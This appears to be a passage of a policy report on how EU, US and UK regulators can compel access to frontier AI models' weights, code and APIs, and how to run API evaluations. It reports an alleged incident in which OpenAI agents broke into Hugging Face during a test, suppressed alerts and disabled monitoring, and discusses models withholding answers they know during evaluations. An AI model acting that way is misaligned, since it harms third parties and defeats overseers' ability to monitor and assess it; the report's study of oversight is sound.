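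The Court disagreed, according to its own summary of the case (Court of Justice of the European Communities, 1980). Under the competition regulation of the time, the Commission could issue a binding decision requesting information only after a simple request had failed. The article on inspections had no such rule. A related article mentioned inspections under a simple authorisation "or" under a formal decision, and the Court read these as alternatives, with the choice depending on the features of each case.

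National Panasonic also argued that skipping the informal stage was disproportionate unless the matter was very grave, urgent and secret. The Court also rejected this argument, because the Commission only wanted the information it needed to assess a possible infringement. Gale (1981), in *National Panasonic (U.K.) Ltd. v. Commission of the European Communities*, criticised the judgment. The parliamentary report behind the regulation had described two stages for inspections too, and a member of the Commission had said the same in the European Parliament in 1961. Gale thought the Court should have considered this history because the text was ambiguous. But the judgment stood, and the 2003 regulation that replaced the old one dropped the two stages even for information requests.

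The case weakens industry's reading of the AI Act. CCIA Europe wanted the implementing regulation to state that access to a model is a last resort, but the Court has already read an "or" much like the one in Article 92(3) as a free choice between investigative powers. But the inspection in Slough was a surprise partly because a company can destroy documents if it knows that inspectors are coming. A provider can't easily erase what a model has learned, although it could delete logs or offer a different version for testing. A court might therefore expect a better explanation for skipping a step in a model evaluation than the Court did in 1980.

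Newer EU laws on technology companies also do not prescribe an order of steps. Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, lets the Commission inspect the premises of the largest ones and require access to and explanations of their IT systems and algorithms. Article 72 lets it order access to databases and algorithms to monitor compliance. The Digital Markets Act covers the largest digital companies, called gatekeepers. Article 21 lets the Commission demand access to their data and algorithms by simple request or binding decision, and Article 23 lets it carry out inspections.

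Neither law requires the Commission to try less intrusive measures before using these powers, though it may use them only as far as necessary. In January 2025, the Commission simultaneously requested internal documents about the social network X's recommender system, ordered X to preserve other documents, and asked for access to some of its commercial APIs.

Under Article 82 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission can ask national authorities to seek a temporary block on a service only after exhausting its other powers to end the infringement. As with Article 74(13) of the AI Act, the presence of this condition here and its absence from the access powers is good evidence, though not proof, that legislators did not want it to apply to those powers.

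Still, a provider under the AI Act has an argument that National Panasonic lacked, because Article 78(2) limits requests to data that is "strictly necessary". In competition cases, EU courts generally apply a less demanding test, asking whether the Commission could reasonably suppose that the information would help it establish an infringement. "Strictly" ought to require more than that, so the AI Office would be taking a risk if it relied on competition cases alone.

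### What judges check and what the Commission must explain

If a company refuses to let competition inspectors in, the Commission may need help from the national police, which in some countries requires a judge's approval. *Roquette Frères SA v Directeur général de la concurrence* (2002) concerned a French company that the Commission suspected of fixing prices. A judge in Lille had authorised a search without seeing any evidence. The Court of Justice held that the judge must check that the search is not arbitrary or disproportionate to the subject of the investigation, but may not demand the evidence in the Commission's file.

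The Commission must explain in detail what infringement it suspects and the company's part in it, show that it has solid grounds for suspicion, and say as precisely as possible what evidence it is looking for. If the explanation is not detailed enough, the judge must ask for more before refusing. The judge can refuse if the suspected harm is so slight, the company's role so limited or the evidence so peripheral that a search would be clearly disproportionate.

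Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission no power to enter premises by force, so a national judge will not normally be involved. The General Court would review the Commission's decision afterwards if the provider sued. The *Roquette* list is still a good guide to what a judge would want to know about a demand for weights. For example, a provider whose model is barely more capable than many others could argue that its weights are peripheral to any systemic risk.

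Every inspection decision must state its subject and purpose. According to the Court of Justice's 1989 judgment in Case 97/87, this shows the company how far its duty to cooperate extends and protects its rights of defence. The amount of detail required depends on the stage of the case. In *HeidelbergCement* (C-247/14 P, 2016), the Court annulled a decision in which the Commission sent a cement company a very long and varied list of questions but described the suspected infringement only vaguely. The Commission could have been more precise, because it sent the questions more than two years after its first inspections and had already collected a good deal of information.

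A regulator that starts with light methods may have read the provider's documents and queried the model for months before it asks for weights, so a court will expect it to say exactly what it still doesn't know. A regulator that asks for weights on the first day may give less detail about its suspicion, but it will find it harder to explain why no lighter method would work.

The Court also limits what inspectors may look for. In *Deutsche Bahn* (C-583/13 P, 2015), the Commission had ordered a search of the German railway company over the price of electricity for trains. Before the search, it told its inspectors about a separate complaint concerning freight terminals. They found documents about the terminals, and the Commission ordered two further inspections on that subject. The Court annulled the decisions ordering those two inspections because the Commission had briefed its inspectors on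 a suspicion outside the stated subject of the first search. It also held that the Commission does not need a court's permission before every inspection, as long as courts can fully review it afterwards.

Inspectors don't have to ignore information they find by chance. In *Dow Benelux NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1989), the Court allowed the Commission to open a new inquiry based on such information. Experts given access to a model for virology tests could therefore report an obvious security hole they came across. But the AI Office could not send them in for virology while also asking them to check whether the model had memorised copyrighted books.

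A copy of the weights makes this limit harder to police. If the experts run an agreed list of tests at the provider's offices, everyone can see whether they keep to the subject. With a copy, they can question the model about anything months later without the provider knowing. The Commission can promise in the decision to use the copy only for the stated purpose, and a provider could fairly ask for records showing whether it has done so.

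### Sensitive documents and the virtual data room

The dispute between the Commission and Facebook's Irish subsidiary, now Meta Platforms Ireland, is probably the best example of how courts handle material that is both useful and sensitive. The Commission suspected Facebook of anticompetitive behaviour in its use of data and in Facebook Marketplace. According to *T-451/20* (2026), a set of slides on the case, the Commission first asked for certain categories of internal documents in March 2019, and Meta sent only a handful. The Commission made further requests in November 2019, and in May 2020 it ordered the company to produce documents containing particular search terms.

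Meta objected that the search terms would capture large numbers of irrelevant documents, including employees' private and medical information. In October 2020 the President of the General Court suspended part of the order until the Commission had set up a special procedure. Meta would use a virtual data room for documents that were unrelated to its business and contained sensitive personal data. As few investigators as possible would examine them there, with an equal number of Meta's lawyers present. The lawyers could comment before any document went into the case file. The Commission then wrote this procedure into its decision.

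The General Court dismissed Meta's main action in May 2023. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023), Meta had not shown that the request went beyond what was necessary or that the data room gave sensitive data too little protection. The Commission must give reasons for a demand, but the company then has to show specifically what is wrong with it. Meta's appeal, summarised in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-496/23 P* (2024), disputed the General Court's finding that an "overall assessment" of necessity was not appropriate. The General Court had reviewed only the search terms that Meta specifically challenged. A provider facing a list of APIs, code, weights and logs should likewise expect to contest each item separately.

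In February 2026, Advocate General Rantos, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed that it dismiss Meta's appeals (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). In his view, the Commission must state the subject and the suspected infringement but need not show at that stage why each document is relevant (Law Society of Ireland, *EU court urged to reject Meta appeal*, 2026). The Court is free to disagree with him.

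The data room is a closer parallel to accessing a provider's servers than to testing weights in a secure room. The basic idea is the same for weights, since a court can change how the Commission examines material without preventing the examination. But the data room was for private material that mostly had nothing to do with the case, whereas weights would be the main object of an evaluation. Server logs may contain users' conversations about their health or politics, so an AI Office that demanded them without a filter would face much the same objection that the Commission met in 2020.

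The case also shows that a provider can get quick relief if disclosure would do lasting damage. A lawsuit doesn't by itself suspend a Commission decision, so the provider has to apply for a suspension and show, among other things, that the harm would be serious and irreparable. A leak of weights would surely cause such harm, but the provider would find it harder to show that a leak from the Commission was likely enough to justify a suspension.

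### Trade secrets and property rights

Secrecy alone is a poor reason to refuse the Commission access to weights or source code, even though they are among a provider's most valuable secrets. In *SEP v Commission* (C-36/92 P, 1994), a case about a gas supply contract, the Court of Justice held that a company cannot rely on business secrets to resist a decision ordering it to give the Commission a document. Lexploria, a legal database, reproduces the headnote.

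The company, a Dutch electricity producer, legitimately feared that the Commission would pass the contract to the Dutch authorities, as it normally would have, because the Dutch state had an interest in a competing gas supplier. The Court limited what the Commission could pass on and gave the company a chance to contest the transfer. The ruling suggests that an AI provider should spend less effort arguing that its weights are secret and more on contesting who would see them after the AI Office. It would have an obvious objection to outside experts who also work for a competitor.

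The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 doesn't change this, because it treats obtaining a trade secret as lawful where EU or national law requires or allows it. The Charter gives providers a little more protection, through the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16) and the right to property, including intellectual property (Article 17). Whether weights count as property under Article 17 is unsettled. Even if they do, a provider that lets inspectors test its model still owns it and can still sell access to it, so the essence of the right is probably intact. Publishing the weights would be different, because the provider could never regain exclusive use of them.

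Trade secrets therefore matter mainly when a court compares kinds of access and weighs the harm against the demand's aims. If two kinds of access would answer the question equally well, the Commission must choose the one that exposes less. The Commission's safeguards also reduce the harm to be weighed. PwC's *General Court to dismiss action by Meta Platforms against Commission's request* reports that the judges assessed the data room this way, asking whether its disadvantages were disproportionate to the aims.

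The European Commission's implementing regulation bars it from disclosing business secrets from its fining proceedings, with some exceptions. Under one important exception, named outside lawyers and technical experts working for a provider can see the unredacted file once the Commission has sent the provider its preliminary findings. The file may include documents from other companies. The lawyers and experts may not pass the contents on to their client, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document if the likely harm outweighs its importance for the defence. CCIA Europe had asked for access on a need-to-know basis. A provider would have reason to worry if its weights ended up in a file about a competitor, and the Commission could avoid this problem by recording test results instead of keeping the weights.

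### What a reasoned access decision should contain

Some parts of an access decision are legal requirements, while others are precautions that follow from the proportionality test but no court has yet required for an AI model.

| Element | What the decision should state | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis and purpose | Compliance or systemic risk, and the suspected breach or danger | Settled: Article 92(4) |
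| Grounds for suspicion | The facts behind the concern, in more detail if the inquiry is well advanced | Duty to give reasons settled; the detail required for AI is inferred from *Roquette* and *HeidelbergCement* |
| Question to answer | What the evaluators need to find out and how the access would help | Partly settled: access must be appropriate to the objectives; a precise question is inference |
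| Items requested | Technical means, tools, components and conditions, such as the model version | Settled: Regulation 2026/1755, Article 2(1) |
| Lighter options | Why each plausible alternative would be less effective | Inference from Article 78(2) and *Fedesa* |
| Place and custody | Why the tests can't take place on the provider's premises, if the Commission wants a copy | Inference |
| Safeguards | Who will have access, what may leave the premises and when the Commission will delete it | Confidentiality duty settled; details inferred from the Meta case |
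| Limits on use | A bar on searching for matters outside the stated subject | Rule settled in competition law; its use for model tests is inference |
| Deadline and penalties | The period for giving access and the fines for refusing | Settled: Article 92(4) |

When the Commission demands a model's weights, its decision should explain why an API test, or a week in the provider's offices, would not answer the question. The AI Office can do this in a page with little effort. Without that page, a judge would have no stated reason to check, and the Commission would have to defend its demand with arguments that it should have put in the decision. The Commission might still leave out the lighter options because of National Panasonic, where the company complained that the decision gave no reason for skipping an informal inspection, and the Court found it sufficient that the Commission had stated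 the purpose and the penalties. But that case was decided under the old competition regulation, which didn't limit the Commission to what was "strictly necessary".

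## Powers and legal limits in the United States and the United Kingdom

As of early December 2026, no US statute expressly lets a regulator demand access to the internals of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). Federal testing before release is voluntary. California and New York require developers to publish and report information, but not to open their models to officials. Agencies with general investigative powers could still try to demand code or weights, and a court would have to decide how far those powers reach. The United Kingdom also tests frontier models by agreement. Two UK regulators can order companies to run tests, but only for online safety and competition.

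### Voluntary testing in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the federal government. In August 2024 its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

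Voluntary access can be fairly deep. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that it had given CAISI and its British counterpart model versions without safeguards, internal documents about its filters, and the filters' raw scores. But the developer decides what to offer, and CAISI can't fine a developer that refuses. CAISI's independence is also in doubt. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre have been reporting informally to a White House office. The article calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI's new name.

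Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a second voluntary route, for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. This maximum is about as long as the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. The order doesn't define "access", which could mean an API, the weights or something in between, and it expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

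The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes.

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed an accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline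 to finish their work.

These arrangements may be less voluntary than they look. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled them for everyone, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The order relied on export controls, a use that Egan's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) discusses as "unprecedented". The order restricted who could use the models and gave officials no right to examine them. Still, a developer that knows the government can cut off its customers' access will probably hesitate to refuse a testing request.

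### State laws and general investigative powers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may remove trade secrets from what they publish but must keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't give the state access to the model.

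New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Even the stricter version the legislature first passed would have given officials access to a nearly unredacted safety plan but not to the model.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which pursues unfair and deceptive business practices, has broader investigative powers. It can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, physical objects, written reports, answers to questions and testimony. In July 2023 it sent OpenAI about 20 pages of questions and document requests on subjects such as training, data security and false statements about people. The statute's definition of documents includes electronic files, so it arguably covers source code and even weights. It fits API access less well because an API is a continuing service.

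The FTC also needs a connection to a suspected unfair or deceptive practice. If a company promises to delete users' chats, the code that handles deletion is clearly relevant. If it advertises that its model refuses dangerous requests, the FTC can test that claim as a customer, so it would have to explain what access to the weights would add. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw a demand, and the FTC must go to a federal court to enforce one. No published ruling decides whether the FTC can obtain a frontier model's weights this way.

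The Defense Production Act, a law about supplies for national defence, may provide broader powers. Section 705 lets the President obtain information and inspect premises and property as needed to administer the Act, although the power lapses unless Congress renews it. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Act to require reports about large training runs and safety tests, but not access to weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An attempt to use section 705 to gain access to weights would surely end up in court.

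### Bills that would compel access

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would give the government the access that current law doesn't. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. On request, developers would have to supply materials "necessary to carry out the program", which could include source code, training data, weights and architectural details.

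The bill sets no order for these requests. It requires only that they be necessary for the programme's tasks, which range from adversarial testing to proposals for possible nationalisation. The duty to cooperate would also apply to a company that had only taken steps to start a training run, so officials could ask for material long before release. A developer could not release its system while refusing a valid request and would face fines of at least $1 million a day, but the model would not have to pass a test.

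The bill doesn't say where the Energy Department should keep the weights, who could see them or when it would have to delete them. This is a serious omission, because the bill could bring the weights of every leading American model into one department. The programme's classified testing would offer only some protection.

Congress hasn't passed the bill, which the bill-tracking site PolicySoup lists as still in committee (*S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview*). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill. A broader draft from Senator Blackburn's office includes a title with the same main section headings as S. 2938. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

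*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals that would put a regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Banned while the developer fails to take part or supply requested material |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
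| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developer would need approval first |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would change escalation most, because evaluators who already work inside a company don't have to start with an API. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three newer proposals, but note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

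Other efforts are less advanced or less specific. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. The three newer proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework involves a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but had not reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

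### Constitutional limits on demands and inspections

A US agency needs statutory authority to demand access. Even then, the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, limits how it can use that authority against a company. The legal test depends on whether the agency demands material or sends inspectors.

For written demands, courts start with *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to file reports showing that they were obeying an earlier order. The Supreme Court held that such a demand is valid if it meets three requirements:

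1. The inquiry is within the agency's authority.
2. The demand is not too indefinite.
3. The information is reasonably relevant.

Under *Morton Salt*, the agency may investigate even if it only wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. Unlike the EU's proportionality test, *Morton Salt* doesn't require the agency to choose the least onerous method.

If an agency suspected a company of lying about its filters, a court would probably uphold a request for the code that filters a named model's answers. A request for "all code" might be too indefinite. Weights are easy to specify, so a company would more likely dispute their relevance or the burden of producing them. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a federal appeals court said that a demand goes too far if it threatens to unduly disrupt or seriously hinder a business. Copying a file hardly does that, so the company would have to argue that the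 risk of theft is itself an unreasonable burden. That argument is sensible but largely untested for AI models. For API access, the harder question is usually whether the agency has the authority to demand it, because many statutes cover only existing records.

Inspectors who want to enter premises normally need consent or a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court sided with an Idaho business owner who had turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. But the Court required less for an inspection warrant than for a criminal search warrant. An inspector can show either specific evidence of a violation or that the visit follows a reasonable, neutral inspection plan. For AI, such a plan might cover every model above a certain computing threshold once a year. If a statute authorised it, inspectors could then examine code or test weights on site without suspecting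 the developer of a violation. An API test that officials run from their own offices doesn't involve entering premises.

Closely regulated industries are an exception to the warrant requirement. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard that had uncovered stolen vehicles. The Court allowed such inspections if the government has a substantial interest, inspections without a warrant are necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute limits the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

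AI developers probably don't fall within this exception today. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court named only four industries that it had recognised as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, even though they need licences and follow many rules, partly because they pose no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". A developer whose model can help build weapons would find it harder to argue that it poses no such risk. A licensing law such as the MONITOR Act would strengthen the government's case, but the government would still have to show why inspectors couldn't get a warrant first, since a model's abilities can't disappear overnight the way stolen car parts can.

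*Patel* also matters for written demands. Los Angeles made hotels show their guest records to police on the spot, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down this rule because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. Police could still guard the records during a review if they suspected tampering.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has a similar weakness because it provides no procedure for contesting a request before the daily fines start. A developer that considered a demand for its weights excessive might owe $30 million after contesting it for a month. A court might decide that the developer's ability to sue is enough protection, but Congress could avoid the problem by pausing the fines during a quick review. The same safeguard should apply to compelled API access and source code. It isn't needed when officials buy access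 to a public API, since the Supreme Court held in *Maryland v. Macon* (1985) that an officer who buys something on open sale isn't conducting a search.

### Trade secrets in government hands

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the pesticide maker Monsanto objected to the Environmental Protection Agency's plans to disclose its test data and use them to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, but that whether there was a taking depended on the legal protection the data had when Monsanto submitted them.

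Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. Data submitted before 1972 had no such guarantee, so using or disclosing it was not a taking. After 1978 companies knew from the statute how the agency could use and disclose their data, and Monsanto still chose to submit data in return for permission to sell its products, so use or disclosure on those terms was not a taking either.

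If a law guarantees the secrecy of a developer's weights or source code and an official later publishes them, the developer would have a strong claim for compensation. Confidential testing by the government is much less likely to be a taking, particularly if the developer keeps the weights. Ordinary API answers usually reveal the least, though a very large number of them could help a competitor copy some of the model's abilities.

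Congress could try to avoid compensation by making disclosure a condition of release, as the later pesticide law did. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) makes this less certain, because the Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a special government benefit. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products, which would help the government with a dangerous model. A right to compensation generally doesn't let a company stop a disclosure beforehand, and money can't undo a leak of dangerous weights, so protection has to come mainly from confidentiality and security rules.

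### How civil courts stage source code disclosure

US civil courts have much more experience with source code than AI regulators do, mostly from patent, copyright and trade secret cases. Federal and California rules let the parties to a lawsuit inspect, copy, test or sample electronic information. If the information is a trade secret, a judge can limit how they do it.

California's approach comes from *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), in which a plaintiff suing over a tyre failure wanted the company's rubber formulas. The company must first show that the information is a trade secret. The other side must then show specifically why it needs the secret to prove its case, and a general claim of relevance isn't enough. Finally, the company must explain why a protective order, which limits who sees the material and how they use it, would not be sufficient. If the company proposes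 a less intrusive alternative, it must show why that would be better. Courts applying this test therefore consider alternatives without requiring the other side to try each one first.

Under the model protective order of the federal court in northern California, a company that discloses source code in a lawsuit puts it on a secured computer with no internet connection, usually at its lawyers' office. Approved experts can search and read the code but can't copy it to another device. They can request printouts of limited portions needed for court filings or expert reports, and the company can object if they ask for too much. The company can also object to an expert before that person sees anything.

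AI cases have used similar arrangements for training data. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI in San Francisco agreed to inspect the data on an offline computer at the company's offices. In a case brought by *The New York Times*, OpenAI set up virtual machines for the newspaper's experts, and its engineers accidentally erased some of the experts' search results. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not the original folder structure and file names. A regulator that works on a provider's machines should insist on backups of its own work. Weights need a more elaborate arrangement than code because an offline office computer can't run a frontier model.

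California's suit against OpenAI could eventually raise these questions. The state attorney general served the company with an investigative subpoena on 30 September 2026 and sued on 16 November, after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, investigators learned of more than 50 undisclosed incidents without looking inside a model.

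California is seeking court orders changing OpenAI's practices, civil penalties and the surrender of profits. Press accounts of the complaint mention no demand for code or weights, though the state could request them later, when the parties exchange evidence. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says the attorney general cites OpenAI's own report that agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. The state would therefore have an obvious reason to request the code for the monitoring system and the test environment, along with the logs. A request for the weights would be harder to justify, unless the state wanted to repeat the incident to see whether better controls would have stopped it. Even then, its experts could ask to run the model at OpenAI.

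### Voluntary and statutory access in the United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, has tested leading models since its creation in 2023. In November 2024, it and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. The institute has no statutory power to demand access, so it depends on developers' cooperation. It can negotiate for versions without safeguards, but a developer can limit it to API access.

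Ofcom, the communications regulator, can compel much more under the Online Safety Act 2023. Section 100 lets it require information it needs for its online safety work. Ofcom can also require a company to provide remote access so that officials can watch an algorithm operate in real time, or see the results of a test or demonstration as it runs. Ignoring an information notice can be a crime, and Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

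As passed in 2023, the Online Safety Act covers services through which users share content with each other, search services, and sites that publish pornography. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that a chatbot can fall under the first two categories, for instance if it searches several websites for its answers. Ofcom could then require the company to show how the chatbot handles searches about suicide. It couldn't use the Act to find out whether an unreleased model can design a virus, because its powers are limited to the services and harms that the Act covers.

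The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gives the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) a similar power. Under section 69, the CMA can require a company to generate new information, temporarily change its usual conduct, or perform a specified demonstration or test. The CMA uses these powers to supervise very large technology companies with "strategic market status". It gave Google that status in general search in October 2025, in a decision that covered the AI summaries in Google's search results but not its Gemini assistant. The CMA could, for example, make Google show some users results without the summaries and measure how many more of them visit publishers' websites.

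Ordering a test is a middle option between asking for documents and taking a copy of the model, because the regulator gets new evidence while the code and weights stay with the company. But the company runs the test and may choose a setting or model version that makes the result look better, so the regulator has to specify both in its notice and watch the test where it can. The FTC can require written reports, but its statute has no equally explicit power to order a test. Neither British law covers frontier models in general. If the AI Security Institute suspected that a model could help make biological weapons and the developer refused further testing, neither Ofcom nor the CMA could order the test on that ground.

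## Starting with documents, questions and API tests

A regulator that can demand source code or weights should still usually begin by requesting documents, talking to the provider and testing the model through an API. These steps cost less and expose fewer secrets, and they may settle the matter. If they don't, they at least show the regulator what to ask for next. But the API test has to be good, because a poor one can make deeper access look necessary when better API access would have been enough.

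### Framing the question

The regulator should first write down what it wants to know as a question that evidence could answer. For example, the provider discussed above reported that its model gives no useful help with dangerous viruses. Someone who doubts that claim might be asking whether the product refuses such requests or whether the model has the knowledge. The regulator can check refusals through the public product, but to test for the knowledge it needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse. To find out how carefully the provider ran its own tests, it needs the provider's files.

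Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. As with a legal presumption, whoever wants to overturn the starting assumption has the burden of proof. Suppose a provider claims that its product refuses at least 99% of dangerous requests. The regulator presumes that this is true and sends 1,000 independent dangerous requests. If the product's true rate of answering them is 1%, the highest the claim allows, it should answer about 10, and it would answer more than 15 less than 5% of the time. The regulator could therefore decide in advance to reject the claim if the product answers 16 or more.

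That rule protects the provider from failing by chance, but a product that answered 2% of dangerous requests would still pass about 15% of the time. If the test used 4,000 requests and kept a similar risk of wrongly rejecting the claim, that product would almost never pass.

The amount of evidence a regulator needs should depend on what it plans to do. It needs strong evidence against a provider to impose a fine, but it can investigate further on weaker evidence, because an unnecessary investigation does much less harm than an undeserved fine.

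In this step, the regulator should write a dated page that states the question, the model version and the result that would count as an answer. Without that page, the provider can say that the regulator chose its threshold after seeing the results.

### Documents and dialogue

Documents can show which tests the provider ran, on which version, and who approved the release. Sometimes they are enough to prove a breach, for instance if a provider never carried out a required risk assessment. But they can't prove that a reported test result is correct.

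The regulator should keep a list of what it asked for, what it received and what is still missing. The AI Office will need that list if it has to show that a provider's information was insufficient.

The AI Office's first formal letters, in August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, the letters asked companies whose models have systemic risk additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for failing to reply. The AI Act also allows fines for misleading answers to formal requests. A regulator therefore has more reason to rely on a formal reply than on documents a company volunteers.

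Dialogue is useful for clearing up misunderstandings. For example, an engineer can explain in ten minutes what a score measures. The European Commission describes its regular technical talks with providers as "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if the talks are not enough. These talks are broader than the structured dialogue under Article 92, which prepares for a request for access to a particular model.

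Talks can also make a formal request unnecessary. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the August requests left out some providers because the Commission had been in very close contact with them. This saves both sides work, but a conversation is weak evidence if the parties later disagree about what was said. Officials should write minutes, let the provider correct them, and ask again in writing about any point that a decision might depend on.

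### Why the first test should be through an API

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, mainly because a transcript is direct evidence of what the system did.

They also give practical reasons. The provider doesn't have to reveal its algorithms or data. Auditors can use the same test on models built in different ways, and can keep using it after a provider changes its training methods. The test costs less than other kinds of audit, so auditors can repeat it often. They can also run it before release, on situations no user has met yet.

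For now, the AI Office could hardly examine the internals of every model that raises a question, even with outside help. Pisonero Hernández reported in June 2026 that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Office can appoint outside experts, including members of its 60-member scientific panel. A planned EU centre for evaluating models, which would support the Office, should start work in 2027, according to the European Commission.

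Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows best practice. Documents and interviews are better for those questions, which is a good reason to combine the methods even when the test goes well. Cen and Alur's main argument also depends on API evidence being direct, which is true only if the API serves the model in question, so a regulator has to check that it does.

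Evaluators should save every prompt and answer in a file, with the date, settings and model version. Another evaluator should be able to repeat the test from that file alone.

### What an adequate API test needs

An ordinary customer account is poorly suited to this testing. Charnock and colleagues warn that a released product's safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and that query limits may prevent testers from getting statistically significant results.

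To measure what the model can do, evaluators therefore need a version that doesn't refuse and a way to switch off the filters that screen questions and answers. Testing only this version might overstate the danger to the public, so they should also test the product with its safeguards on to see what a user can get from it. That second test isn't enough by itself, because it might miss an ability that a clever user could still unlock. A version without refusals is dangerous in the wrong hands, so even an API test needs some security.

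Evaluators should also be able to read the model's chain of thought. If a model gives a useless answer to a question about viruses, its reasoning may contain the correct answer and a decision to withhold it, or show that it misread the question. Charnock and colleagues note that such reasoning helps distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from a real limit on ability.

Collecting more answers gives a more precise estimate of how often a model succeeds. If it succeeds in 4 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. If it succeeds in 400 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 37% to 43%. The AI Office can set minimum speed and capacity in its access decision, so it should calculate how many answers it needs before drafting that decision.

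The model must also stay the same throughout the test. Providers often update their models, so an evaluator who compares Monday's results with Friday's may be comparing two versions. Charnock and colleagues recommend continued access to a version after the provider has replaced it, so that others can repeat the work and the provider can't show only its best runs.

Regulators will find it harder to confirm that the model they test is the one the public uses. The provider should state in writing which version the API serves and how it differs from the released product. The regulator can then send the same several hundred questions to both. If the models and settings match, the answers should show a similar pattern, although a similar pattern doesn't rule out small differences between the models. The provider could also supply a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights file, which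 changes if any weight does. But the hash helps only if someone independent can check that the public servers run the same file.

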